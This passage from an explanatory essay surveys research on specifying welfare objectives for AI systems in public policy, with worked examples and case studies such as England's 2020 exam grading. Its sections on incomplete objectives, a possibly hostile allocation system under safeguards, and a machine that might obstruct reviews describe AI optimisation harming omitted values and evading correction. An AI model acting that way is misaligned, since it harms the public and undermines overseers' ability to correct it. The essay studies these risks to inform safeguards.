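They then describe a planner that could achieve this. It has a *world model*, a program that estimates how likely each new state is after each action. For every action, the planner draws many possible next states from the model and asks a random panel of citizens how satisfied they would be in each one. It repeats this from those states, several steps into the future, and then takes the action with the highest estimated total satisfaction. Larger panels and more samples reduce sampling error, but they can't correct a world model whose probabilities are wrong.

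### How accurate the world model must be

The main theorem guarantees that a probably approximately aligned policy exists if the world model satisfies the following condition for every state and every action:

D_KL < ε²(1 − γ)⁴ / (8ΔW²)

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It equals zero only when they match. ΔW is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total discounted welfare.

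Suppose utilities run from 0 to 1, W is the average and γ is 0.9. The discounted total then lies between 0 and 10, so ΔW is 10. Let ε be 1, a tenth of that range. The allowed error is 0.0001 / 800, or 1.25 × 10⁻⁷.

An example with two outcomes shows how small this is. If the true chance of a recession after a tax rise is 50%, the model must put it between 49.975% and 50.025%. Estimating it that precisely from experience would take about four million comparable cases. The model needs the same accuracy for every action in every state the country could reach, including states that have never occurred. If it assigns zero probability to a possible outcome, the divergence is infinite and the guarantee fails. Giving the future more weight makes the condition stricter. With γ at 0.99 and the same tolerance of a tenth, the allowed error is 10,000 times smaller.

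The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a cruder model might still govern well. But people would have no proof of this in advance, which the exercise was meant to provide.

The amount of sampling is also a problem. Even with a perfect model and only two actions, the theorem's bounds require the planner in this example to look at least 64 steps ahead and to sample more than 700 million next states for each action it considers. In a country of ten million, the panel would have to include over 99% of the population. Berdoz and Wattenhofer accept that such policies are unlikely to become a main tool of government, since they would maximise only "a dubious approximation of social welfare".

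The theorem also excludes the minimum, which equates public welfare with the welfare of the worst-off person. In a country of a million people, a random panel of 1,000 has a 99.9% chance of missing that person, and the government can't infer her welfare from other people's answers. A government that uses this measure therefore gets no guarantee unless it asks everyone.

### A weaker guarantee of safety

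Because of these difficulties, Berdoz and Wattenhofer also offer a more modest result that applies to any decision-making system, including a language model whose workings nobody understands. People set a minimum level of welfare. An action is *safe* if, on average over what might follow it, the best possible policy could still reach that minimum. A *safe policy* has a high probability of taking only safe actions.

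The planner acts as a filter between the machine and the world. For each proposed action, it estimates the best total still achievable afterward, and it blocks the action if that estimate doesn't exceed the floor by a set margin. The margin is larger when the world model is worse, or when the planner takes fewer samples or looks less far ahead.

This works with any world model in principle, but a poor one leaves the machine with no permitted action. In the example above, if the floor is 5, half of the highest possible total, a model error above about 0.001 makes the margin so large that no action could pass, even if everyone would be perfectly satisfied forever. For an event with a 50% chance, an error of that size means the predicted probability is off by just over two percentage points, and few economists would claim to predict a recession that accurately.

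When the filter blocks everything, the machine stops operating. Berdoz and Wattenhofer can prove that society is then probably not in a ruinous state, but stopping can also do harm. If a machine that sets the benefit rate each April stops during a year of high inflation, claimants' real incomes fall. The guarantee is also narrow, because it only keeps a good future possible. A safe policy could formally stay above the floor for decades without taking the steps that would bring that future about.

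### What the assumptions exclude

Both results depend on several assumptions, and each one removes something that governments deal with:

- *Welfarism* is the assumption that only people's well-being counts in judging an outcome, and not rights or procedure as such. In this framework a fair hearing can only break a tie between two states with equal welfare. The assumption follows from the conditions on the ranking, so designers may adopt it without noticing.
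- The utilities of different people must be comparable. This excludes the view that nobody can weigh one person's loss against another's gain.
- Preferences stay fixed. Schools, public broadcasting and a smoking ban that people resent at first and later support all change what people want.
- The population stays fixed too, so the framework can't evaluate immigration or family policy properly. People not yet born have no utility in it.
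- Discounting makes distant harm nearly worthless. At γ = 0.9, nuclear waste that leaks in two hundred years has almost no effect on the score.
- Citizens can observe and judge whole states of society. In practice, someone asked about a pension reform would know little about its effect on strangers.

People may also lie about their utilities. If welfare is the minimum utility, either of the two people who score 9 under policy A could get A chosen by claiming a utility of 0.5 for both B and C. Berdoz and Wattenhofer do not require a method that makes honesty the best strategy.

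Values missing from the utilities can suffer more than neglect, since a theorem discussed below shows that optimisation may drive them to an extreme.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow published a result that seemed to rule out such formulas. Suppose Ann ranks roads first, then schools, then parks. Bob ranks schools first, then parks, then roads, and Cara ranks parks first, then roads, then schools. Majorities prefer roads to schools, schools to parks, and parks to roads, so majority voting gives no best option.

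Arrow showed that the problem is general. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) explains, he looked for a method that turns any combination of individual rankings into a ranking for society. The method must follow unanimous preferences, rank each pair of options using only people's preferences about that pair, and not let one person's preferences always decide the result. When there are three or more options, no method meets all these conditions.

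The best reply is that Arrow gave his methods too little information: people's rankings, but no comparison between one person's well-being and another's. In his Nobel lecture, *The Possibility of Social Choice*, the economist Amartya Sen (1999) explains that measuring how strongly each person feels does not help by itself, but comparing people's well-being does, even if we can tell only who is worse off. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, also consider richer information about welfare the most promising way to avoid Arrow's result.

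The comparisons can be rough. In Sen's example, people can accept, without measuring anyone's feelings exactly, that the Emperor Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans together lost. The same applies to policies A and B above. Moving from B to A gives two people three points each and takes three from the third. If the third person's points might deserve more weight, a government that adds up utilities only needs to know whether they deserve more than twice as much as the others'.

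Citizens can also grade each option as "good", "acceptable" or "poor", and society can rank the options by their median grade. This method meets Arrow's conditions, once they are restated for grades, if people mean roughly the same thing by each word. However, using the median is itself a political choice. It favours policy A because it ignores how badly the third person does.

The planner learns about welfare by asking people how satisfied they are. In his reply, Sen warns that people who have long been deprived may adjust their desires to what seems possible. A destitute labourer who has learned to expect little may report a utility of 6, and the planner would send money elsewhere. Sen would instead compare what people are able to do and be, and John Rawls would compare their resources. Either approach corrects the labourer's score, but requires someone other than the labourer to decide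 what a good life requires.

Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, accept that society will never agree on a complete ranking. They would have AI systems follow only the parts on which almost everyone agrees, such as saving lives. This more cautious approach avoids imposing a contested formula but gives little guidance on distribution. It cannot rank policies A, B and C, because every change that helps the third person hurts the other two.

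### The liberal paradox

Comparing utilities doesn't solve the problem of protecting individual rights. The Institute for New Economic Thinking's *Solomonic Judgment vs Sophists, Economists and Calculators* summarises Sen's 1970 proof that no method can always respect unanimous preferences while also letting each person settle even one personal choice.

Sen's example involves a prude, a libertine and a single copy of a scandalous novel. The prude would most like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than have the libertine read it. The libertine would most like the prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than have nobody read it. If each person decides about his own reading, the libertine reads the book and the prude doesn't, even though both would prefer that the prude read it instead.

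If each man's favourite outcome scores 5, his second 3 and his last 1, making the prude read the book has the highest average, geometric mean and minimum. Changing q to switch between these formulas would therefore not protect him from this outcome.

The philosopher Robert Nozick replied that rights shouldn't enter the ranking at all. They settle some matters first, and society ranks whatever options remain. Berdoz and Wattenhofer's framework allows this, because people decide which actions to delegate and could leave out compulsory reading. Korinek and Balwit similarly treat human rights as a part of the social ranking on which people already agree. This works well for rights that forbid something, but less well for a right to legal aid or to a prompt hearing, which has to be funded from the same budget as everything else. Someone also has to remember to specify each right.

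### Options on a par

Every formula so far assumes that one option is better than another, worse, or exactly as good. The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks there is a fourth possibility, that the two are *on a par*. In *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, Goodman (2021) uses her argument to claim that some decisions are beyond AI.

Suppose a town can build either a library or a swimming pool on a site, and its councillors find neither better overall. If the two were exactly equal, adding a reading room to the library would make it better than the pool. Yet many councillors would agree that the extra room improves the library plan and still not think it better than the pool. So the original library and the pool were not equal either. Two numbers can't be related this way, because if neither is greater, they are equal, and any increase to one makes it greater than the other.

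Chang argues that a choice can stay hard even for someone who knows everything relevant, so the councillors may not just be uncertain. Someone choosing between apple pie and lemon sorbet on taste alone may have tried both and still be torn, even if the pie then comes with whipped cream. In her view, people resolve such choices by committing themselves to one option, which gives them a reason they did not have before. Goodman concludes that only people can make such commitments, for example to one of several rival definitions of fairness.

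His conclusion is too strong if it means that a machine can't represent a hard choice. It could give each option a range instead of a single number, say 40 to 60 for the library and 45 to 58 for the pool. Adding a room to the library might raise its range to 41 to 61, which would still overlap with the pool's. The machine could then report that neither is clearly better and return the decision to the council. Once the council commits to one, engineers can write that commitment into the formula. Parity is therefore a good reason to let people choose between some options, but a weak reason to keep machines from comparing them.

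### Are preferences the right material?

Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, object to starting from preferences. A preference shows that someone ranks one option above another, but not why. People build their preferences from reasons and values, often while making the decision, so a number taken from one choice may be a poor guide to the next. Some common values are also hard to express with rewards that depend only on the current state. For example, rewarding a government for keeping its promises requires a state that includes what it promised.

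The usual argument for adding up preferences comes from a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every person and the machine weigh risks consistently, and the machine prefers whatever everyone prefers, then its objective must be a weighted sum of individual utilities. Most power means are not weighted sums, so a machine that maximises one can override a preference everyone shares. Suppose a fair coin toss gives two people utilities of either 9 and 1 or 1 and 9, and a safe policy gives both of them 4. Each expects 5 from the toss and would choose it. A machine that maximises the geometric mean scores the toss at 3 and the safe policy at 4, so it imposes the safe policy against the wishes of both. Defenders of the geometric mean can answer that the toss is certain to leave one person in misery, and that this matters even if the coin is fair.

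Harsanyi's theorem also rules out B, the compromise in the earlier table, because no fixed weights on the three people make it the single best policy. A is best when the third person's weight is less than the other two weights combined, and C is best when it is more.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that the theorem's assumptions hold, because people's preferences are incomplete and comparisons between people need a moral justification that utility theory can't supply. They also argue, as economists once did against central planning, that nobody can collect and process the necessary information. A single system with that task would also give whoever built it enormous power. They propose instead that each AI system follow standards suited to its role and negotiated by the people it affects. A system that advises on hospital funding and one that schedules buses would follow different rules, and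 neither would try to maximise the welfare of humanity.

Most public bodies already work this way, and it makes the problem smaller. But the hospital system still has to divide a fixed budget between cancer care and mental health, and the division implies weights, just as ranking firms did in the loan scheme. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues allow for rules that give extra weight to the worst-off or a veto to those most affected, which are also ways of combining people's judgements. Their proposal changes who negotiates the rule and how much it governs. Letting the public vote on the objective, an option examined below, is similar.

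### The AI Economist

The best-known attempt to optimise a tax policy this way left utilities out of its main objective. Stephan Zheng and colleagues at the software company Salesforce introduced the project in *The AI Economist* (2020) and published a later version in 2022. They simulated an economy in which simple AI agents gather materials, trade and build houses for income. The agents differ in skill, and each learns how much to work. A second AI system, the planner, sets the income tax and learns which rates lead to the best results.

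Training both levels together is unstable because each keeps changing the problem the other has to solve. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), the researchers first let the agents adapt to random taxes before bringing in the planner. They also tested the planner on a one-step economy where a formula by the economist Emmanuel Saez gives the known answer, and it found almost exactly the same tax rates.

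The planner's main objective was equality multiplied by productivity. Productivity is total income. Equality is 1 when everyone has the same income and 0 when one person has all the income. In the full simulation, the planner scored 16% higher on this product than the Saez formula. It also set a higher top tax rate on average than either that formula or the US federal schedule. Compared with an economy without taxes, equality rose by 47% and productivity fell by 11%, so their product rose by about 31%.

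Using the product as the objective involves a value judgment. If the numbers for policies A, B and C were incomes, the policies would score 11, 14 and 15, so the planner would choose C even though it produces the least. The objective also omits leisure, so a tax that led agents to work longer for the same equality would raise the score, even though agents dislike working. The researchers also tried a second objective, the sum of the agents' utilities with more weight on those with low incomes. According to the survey, the ranking of tax policies depends on which objective is used.

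The simulation left out much of what makes tax policy difficult. Its agents could respond only in ways the programmers had given them, so they couldn't move abroad, hire an accountant or vote the planner out. In Berdoz and Wattenhofer's terms, the simulation was the world model, and nobody had measured its error against a real country.

Later projects have mostly tried to make the simulated economy more realistic. TaxAI, which Qirui Mi and colleagues released in 2023, uses a standard economic model of saving and can simulate up to 10,000 households. *LLM Economist* (2025), by Seth Karten and colleagues, replaces the simple agents with language models that play workers, with backgrounds drawn from US census data. Another language model proposes the tax rates. More realistic workers might improve the predictions, but someone still has to choose the welfare function that the tax rates are meant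 to maximize.

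## What optimisation does to a value the formula omits

Any welfare function that people write down will probably leave something out. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted on the political science blog Duck of Minerva, warned that when a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it "will often set the remaining unconstrained variables to extreme values". *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem and proves when it occurs.

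In the model, a person cares about L attributes of the world. Each attribute is a number, and welfare U rises whenever any of them rises. Resources are limited, so raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The person gives a machine an objective that includes only J of the L attributes (J < L). The machine then changes the world step by step, and the person knows only that it will maximise its score on this objective.

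### A town with four services

Suppose a town lets a program divide its budget. Residents care equally about roads, buses, libraries and parks, so welfare is the sum of the four quality levels. No level can fall below 0, and the squares of the four levels can total at most 100. Because of the squares, improving a good service costs more than improving a poor one. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use the same formulas for a website that ranks posts, where the four attributes are advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being.

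The town starts with roads and buses at 3, and libraries and parks at 6. Roads and buses are easy to measure, so the data team rewards the program for the sum of those two levels. If the program wastes nothing and treats each pair alike, the town passes through these states:

| Roads and buses (each) | Libraries and parks (each) | Measured score | True welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
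| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the program raises welfare, because the town was using only 90 of its 100 units and roads and buses can improve without any cuts. The program then moves money from libraries and parks to roads and buses. This still helps at first, because a unit of budget improves a poor service more than a good one. Welfare peaks at 20, when all four services are at 5, and then falls to 14.1, well below where the town began.

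The measured score rises throughout, so an official who watches only the score sees steady success. But the last steps do the most damage. Moving roads and buses from 7 to 7.07 adds 0.14 to the score and lowers residents' welfare by 1.9.

### The two theorems

If the program eventually settles in a single state, as it does here, every omitted attribute will be at its floor (Theorem 1). If it had settled with parks still above 0, it could raise its score by cutting parks slightly and spending the money on roads, so it would not have finished optimising.

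Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that this result is not necessarily bad by itself, because the floor may be tolerable. If a law required the town to keep libraries and parks at 4 or above, the program would end with roads and buses at 5.83 and welfare at 19.7, higher than at the start. Minimum standards can therefore protect a value that the objective ignores, but only if someone sets a minimum for it.

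Theorem 2 gives a condition under which, for any welfare level u, however low, optimising any incomplete objective will eventually push welfare down to u or below, as long as an omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every u, the states that are both feasible and at least as good as u form a *compact* set. Loosely, changing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either infeasible or worse than u.

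The proof starts with all the feasible states whose welfare is at least u. Because this set is compact, one of its states has the highest measured score. Shifting a little from an omitted attribute to a measured one in that state raises the score above the maximum, so the new state must lie outside the set, where welfare is below u. A machine that keeps raising the score will eventually pass the same maximum, and welfare will then be below u.

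For example, a ministry has 10 billion to divide between new roads, x, and its financial reserve, y, both measured in billions. It can borrow without limit, so y can be negative. Its objective includes only roads. Suppose the harm to the public is 2^(−x) + 2^(−y). Each extra billion of roads then reduces harm by half as much as the one before, and each extra billion of debt adds about twice as much harm as the one before.

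| Roads | Reserve | Harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 0.06 |
| 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 15 | −5 | 32 |
| 20 | −10 | 1,024 |

The harm has no upper limit unless the ministry faces a debt ceiling. But if welfare were x + y, it would stay at 10 however much the ministry borrowed, because every billion spent on roads would make up for a billion of debt. The compactness condition rules out this case. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove the converse, that if the condition fails, a machine can fully optimise some incomplete objective while welfare keeps returning to an acceptable level.

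### When the harm does not follow

Both theorems describe a machine that optimises as far as it can. In the town, a program that stopped at 90% of the highest possible score would leave welfare at 18.9, still above the starting level, and would do net harm only past about 94%. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, prove something similar in a more general model of machines that pursue a fixed objective defined by outcomes. Under their conditions, very capable optimisation leads to catastrophe, but limiting the machine's capability by the right amount gives valuable results. In one of their examples, a coding agent that maintains the software for an energy grid would need competence to do serious harm, because the grid runs as before if the agent does nothing, and random changes would rarely cause more than minor problems.

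Officials would find it hard to know when to stop optimising. To see when welfare peaks, they would need a measure of welfare, and if they had one, they could have used it as the objective.

A language model answering a question about the town's budget doesn't search every possible budget for the highest score, so the theorems don't apply to it directly. But developers also train such models on rewards, and *The Policy Cliff* (2025) proves that behaviour optimal for a reward with a missing term is suboptimal for the full aim.

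Spare resources can also prevent the harm. With a budget of 122 units, the town could have roads and buses at 5 and keep libraries and parks at 6. This helps only if the objective has a ceiling, for instance if levels above 5 add nothing to the score. Without a ceiling, the program spends the spare money on roads and buses and then starts cutting libraries and parks.

The theorems also assume that lowering an omitted attribute frees something the machine can use, but often it doesn't. If better buses take cars off the road, the air gets cleaner even if the formula omits air quality, and making the air dirtier wouldn't improve the buses. The harm an omission causes therefore depends on whether the omitted value competes with the measured ones, and people have to find that out case by case.

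### Listing every value with the wrong weights

An objective can include every attribute and still weigh them too simply. The philosopher Sven Neth objected that Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had considered only objectives with missing attributes. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) then tested the natural response of putting everything into the objective.

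Cross and colleagues studied states in which no attribute can rise without another falling. They proved that each such state, however little people like it, scores highest under some objective that rewards every attribute. In one of their examples, a restaurant is run by an AI system whose objective rewards both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If meals have enough weight, the highest-scoring plan serves as many as possible and gives up satisfaction entirely.

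The size of the error matters, however, and a roughly right weight on parks is much better than none. If the town's program counts all four services but gives roads and buses twice the weight of the others, welfare ends at 19, only 1 below the best possible. If it gives them ten times the weight, welfare ends at 15.5.

Testing an objective before use may not reveal that it is bad. In another of the paper's examples, a machine controls two switches at a railway junction, which gives four possible settings. Its objective assigns three of them exactly the values people do. The fourth makes the trains collide, and the objective ranks it highest. In a test, the objective would match people's values on 75% of settings, but the machine would then choose the crash. Cross and colleagues stress that they have proved only that such objectives exist, not that training is likely to produce them.

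### Goodhart's law

These results are closely related to *Goodhart's law*, usually stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, trace it to a remark on monetary economics by Charles Goodhart, which Keith Hoskin reworded and Marilyn Strathern made popular. In the town, the law holds because measured and unmeasured services compete for money.

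It can also hold because of errors in measurement. Majka and El-Mhamdi treat a measured score as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal among cases with ever higher scores. If both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more than the error, the score gradually stops being informative but the goal keeps rising, which they call benign. If huge errors are more common than huge successes, most of the very highest scores come from errors, and the goal may stay below its maximum or even fall to its minimum. A council that picks the contractor with the best score out of a thousand should therefore worry more about how often a score is wildly wrong than about the average error.

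### Limiting changes and revising the objective

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. One is to forbid the machine from affecting anything the objective doesn't mention. If the objective values the measured attributes as people do, every gain in the score is then a real gain. In the town, the program would keep libraries and parks at 6, raise roads and buses to 3.74 and then stop, leaving welfare at 19.5.

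This is safe but hard to build, because the machine would have to protect many things that nobody has listed. Researchers have instead tried *impact penalties*, which lower a machine's score for changing the world in general. Such a penalty applies to welcome changes as well as harmful ones, and governments adopt most policies to change something.

The other remedy is to revise the objective at regular intervals, but this alone guarantees nothing, because a machine could wreck the parks for a tiny improvement in the roads before the first review. In the worst case, the only safe choice is to switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an *efficient* machine, which lowers an omitted attribute only when doing so helps raise a measured one.

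People must then choose the right attributes to measure. The *sensitivity* of an attribute is the welfare gained from spending one more unit of resources on it. If the objective contains the attributes with the highest sensitivity, small increases in the score also increase welfare. In the town, these attributes are roads and buses, where a unit of budget initially buys twice as much welfare as in libraries and parks. The council would reward roads and buses, check regularly, and stop when all four sensitivities are equal, which happens when each attribute is at 5.

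Combining the remedies is guaranteed to lead to the best possible state, but it requires the assumptions behind both, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell accept that each is hard to meet in practice. At each review, the council rewards only the service with the highest sensitivity and the one with the lowest, and the program leaves the other two alone:

1. Roads and parks both move to 5.24, which raises welfare from 18 to 19.5.
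2. Buses and libraries both move to 4.74, and welfare reaches 19.97.
3. Roads and libraries both move to 5.
4. Buses and parks both move to 5, and welfare reaches 20.

At each review, the council needs to see the state of all four services and judge where the next unit of budget would help most, but it never needs an objective that includes all four. The reviews must also come quickly relative to the program's changes, and the program must not obstruct them, an assumption examined below. In the British probation reform, reviews would have come too slowly, because reoffending figures took two years to arrive.

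### Reading values from the present state of the world

Officials might not have to list every value if a machine could infer some of them. *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World* (Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues, 2019) starts from the observation that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves. A robot that enters a room and finds an unbroken vase can infer that someone has been walking around the vase.

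Shah and colleagues' method gives the robot one snapshot of a simulated room where a person, Alice, has been active for a while. For each of many things Alice might care about, the robot works out how likely her actions would have been to leave the room in this state. It picks the values that make the snapshot most likely and adds them to its written objective. The researchers compared this method with two impact penalties, one for any departure from the initial state and one for changes that make other states harder to reach.

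| Test | Inferring values from the room | Impact penalties |
|---|---|---|
| A vase stands in the robot's path | Avoids it | Both avoid it |
| A toy train moves around the room | Leaves it running | One breaks the train to keep it in place |
| Alice has been collecting apples, but the objective is blank | Collects apples | Neither collects any |
| The train needs a battery, but the objective doesn't mention the train | Supplies one | Neither supplies one |
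| A vase stands far from any route Alice would have taken | Breaks it | Both avoid it |

Inference may suit public policy better than a penalty because people want some side effects, as Alice wants the battery to be used up. The distant vase shows the main weakness of inference. Alice never had a reason to go near the vase, so its survival is no evidence of whether she valued it. (The robot did avoid this vase when it was unsure where Alice had started.) Similarly, a town that has never flooded offers little evidence of how much its residents would pay to stay dry.

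Shah and colleagues also note that people may depend on things they did nothing to bring about. The atmosphere contains oxygen in spite of human activity, so their method would not infer that people want to breathe it. The method also needs a list of features that might matter and an accurate account of how the world works, and the researchers supplied both by hand. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) extends the idea to more complex simulated robots, but concludes that information inferred this way cannot fully replace direct guidance about the task.

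Public institutions raise a further problem because their present state reflects past power and accidents as well as preferences. A system that treated the town's budget of 3, 3, 6, 6 as a deliberate choice by residents would infer that they value libraries and parks twice as much as roads and buses, when they actually value all four equally. Bus riders may have had less influence on the council.

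### Why behaviour does not settle what people value

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) raise a deeper objection to inferring values from behaviour in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. Behaviour depends on what someone wants and on how well they pursue it, and an observer has to work out both from the behaviour alone.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that any set of values can fit any behaviour if the observer may choose a suitable theory of how the person makes decisions. Suppose a council closes its library every winter. It may be perfectly rational and want the library closed. It may have no preferences and follow a habit. Or it may want the library open but always choose the action that serves its aims worst. All three explanations fit every closure, and watching the council for another fifty winters would not show which is right.

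Scientists usually deal with such problems by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this preference doesn't help here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A realistic account of human values has to include a long list of biases, such as forgetfulness and short-sightedness, so it is more complicated than the three absurd accounts of the council. Reversing both the values and the reasoning in the realistic account also gives an opposite account that is about equally simple.

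They compare the result with David Hume's argument that no one can derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption. A machine that infers values needs *normative assumptions*, such as which human choices are mistakes, and it can't get these from observation alone.

Inference can still be useful despite this. The method of Shah and colleagues already makes such an assumption, namely that Alice usually picks actions that serve her aims and makes errors at random. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that people often agree about when someone is acting irrationally, so many useful assumptions may be uncontroversial. Few people would think that a pedestrian who trips wanted to fall. In politics, however, parties often disagree about whether a closure was a mistake or a choice, and a machine that infers the public's values has to adopt one side's view.

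### Limits for a machine whose aim is uncertain

Officials may also accept that they can't verify an AI system's aim and instead limit the damage it could do. In *Friend or Foe*, Fudenberg and Liang (2026) model this approach with an AI system that decides who receives a treatment. Treating someone is worth 1 if it helps and −1 if it harms, and leaving someone untreated is worth 0. The system either shares the designer's aim or works directly against it, and the designer doesn't know which.

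The designer has two safeguards. A *treatment rate* fixes how many people in each group the system must treat, which auditors can easily check. *Input restrictions* limit how much the system's data can reveal about who would benefit. The designer then compares plans by a weighted average of the best and worst cases.

The numbers in Fudenberg and Liang's medical example also work for a training course. Suppose 900 people are out of work, and the course would help 400 of them and waste months of the other 500's time. A cautious ministry puts a weight of 5/8 on the worst case and 3/8 on the best.

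| Plan | Best case | Worst case | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Send nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Send 400, with full data | +400 | −400 | −100 |
| Send 150, with full data | +150 | −150 | −37.5 |
| Send 150, with restricted data | +150 | −50 | +25 |

With full data, a hostile system can find exactly the people the course would harm. Lowering the number from 400 to 150 reduces the possible harm and the possible benefit by the same amount. Fudenberg and Liang prove that this one-for-one trade-off always holds when the designer limits only the treatment rate. A ministry that cares more about the worst case than the best would then do better to make the decision itself.

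Restricting the data improves the trade-off. In the last plan, the data can identify people who are certain to benefit, but can't pick out any group in which fewer than a third would benefit. Even if the system is hostile, at least 50 of the 150 people it sends will therefore benefit. When most people in a group would not benefit, the best restriction gives the system data that reveal clear benefit but only limited data about clear harm. When most would benefit, the system should instead have data that reveal clear harm and only limited data about clear benefit.

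The model also ranks groups by how safely a designer can delegate decisions about them. In another example, treatment helps 4/9 of the youngest patients, 7/10 of the middle group and 1/10 of the oldest. As the designer becomes more cautious, they should take back decisions about the oldest group first and the youngest last, even though the youngest group is the least predictable. The system can add little for the oldest group, because treating none of them is already right nine times out of ten. Restricting the data also protects that group poorly, because no restriction can guarantee a success rate above the group's average of 1/10.

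These guarantees need more knowledge than a ministry usually has. It must know how often the treatment helps in each group and how much the data could reveal, but a capable system might combine harmless-looking records in ways nobody expected. Fudenberg and Liang also assume that the designer's measure of benefit is correct. If the ministry counts a course as a success whenever someone finds a job, without checking whether the job lasts, neither safeguard will correct the omission. A system that faithfully pursues that incomplete measure is neither fully aligned nor fully hostile, and Fudenberg and Liang leave such partial alignment for future work.

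## Specification in systems that allocate grades, school hours, care and organs

Governments ran partly aligned systems of this kind well before language models could advise them. In four cases from England, Boston, the wider United States and the UK, officials or firms turned a popular aim into a formula that left something out. The systems used ordinary statistics or route-planning software, and most date from before 2020, so they provide little evidence about current AI. They are useful because outsiders have since examined the objective, the records and the harm in unusual detail.

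Such harm can have several causes. The designers may have written a poor specification when their records would have supported a better one. The data may have been missing or too misleading for any specification to work well. Or the system may have carried out, and made visible, a political choice that would have hurt someone under any formula. The remedy depends on the cause. Parliament can debate a political dispute that a better formula can't settle, but debate won't supply missing records.

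### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the government cancelled England's summer exams because of the pandemic, and Ofqual, the exam regulator, had to arrange grades without them. The public aim, according to Ofqual's *Executive summary* (2020), was to give each student the grade they would most likely have achieved in the exam. The education secretary also directed Ofqual to keep the national spread of grades close to that of earlier years. Teachers submitted a grade for every student and ranked the students in each subject.

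The two aims conflicted because teachers were optimistic. Their grades would have given an A or A* to about 38% of entries at A-level, the exams that decide most university places, compared with about 25% in 2019.

Ofqual called its chosen model "direct centre-level performance", where a centre is a school or college (*Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications*, 2020). For each subject at each school, the model started from the previous three years' grades. It adjusted them if the 2020 students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors, then assigned the resulting set of grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

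Suppose 20 students at a school took A-level maths, and past classes there had earned 5% As, 20% Bs, 35% Cs, 30% Ds and 10% Es. With no adjustment, the model gave one A, four Bs, seven Cs, six Ds and two Es. Even if the teacher thought three students deserved an A, the second and third in the ranking got a B, however good their work was, and the bottom two got an E.

Past results are a poor guide for very small classes, so the model used the teachers' grades alone for classes of about five or fewer and gave them some weight for classes of up to about 15. Small classes are more common in private schools, so affluent schools escaped much of the downgrading, as Coyle pointed out in her Brookings essay. The share of A-level entries with an A or A* rose by 4.7 percentage points at private schools, 2 points at comprehensive state schools and 0.3 points at sixth-form and further education colleges.

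The unstated value was that students should succeed or fail on their own work. The model lowered 39.1% of the A-level grades that teachers submitted, and it lowered about 3.5% of all submitted grades by two grades or more. The best students at schools with weak past results had the most to lose, and some lost university places that depended on a particular grade.

Ministers' direction to Ofqual was public, and people did warn them, so Coyle is too generous to them in thinking that openness about grade inflation might have brought a warning. Schools Week's *John Dickens* (2021), a file of emails released under freedom of information law, includes a warning from before results day that inequality would be "baked into the system" if grades depended mainly on a school's past. The writer also complained that the model would not account for schools that were improving. But Ofqual published the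 full model only on results day, 13 August, so critics could not calculate beforehand how many students it would hurt.

Students protested, and four days later the government gave in. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) explains that each student received the higher of the teachers' grade and the calculated one. The share of top A-level grades rose by about 13 percentage points in a year. Ofqual later conceded in *An evaluation of centre assessment grades from summer 2020* that the original process "did not command public confidence". Teachers set the grades again in 2021, exams returned in 2022, and England has not used the model since.

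A better formula would have helped only a little. Without an exam, nobody had the evidence to tell an exceptional student at a weak school from an ordinary student with an optimistic teacher. Teachers had never ranked earlier classes, so Ofqual had to test the model using rankings from real exam marks, which probably made it look more accurate than it was. The government could hold grades down and wrong some students, or accept the teachers' grades and devalue everyone else's. It did the first, then switched to the second within a week. The main cause was therefore a political choice that missing data made painful, and the model exposed it. The treatment of small classes, however, was a fault in the specification, because Ofqual could have lowered grades in small classes by the average amount that teachers overestimate.

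### Boston's school start times

A team from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) won a competition run by Boston's public schools to find a better way to plan bus routes. The district then had the team help redesign the opening hours of its 125 schools. The main public aim was to let high school students sleep later, since research links sleep to better brain function and test scores. GBH's *Boston Public Schools Reverses Decision To Change Start Times* (2017) reports that officials had to open elementary schools earlier to control transport costs.

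Sleep and cost are connected because schools share buses. Suppose a district has 90 bus routes, each of which takes an hour. If every school opens at 8:30, the district needs 90 buses. If the routes are split evenly among schools that open at 7:30, 8:30 and 9:30, each bus can run three routes, and the district needs only 30. A district that wants teenagers to start later without buying more buses must make other students start earlier.

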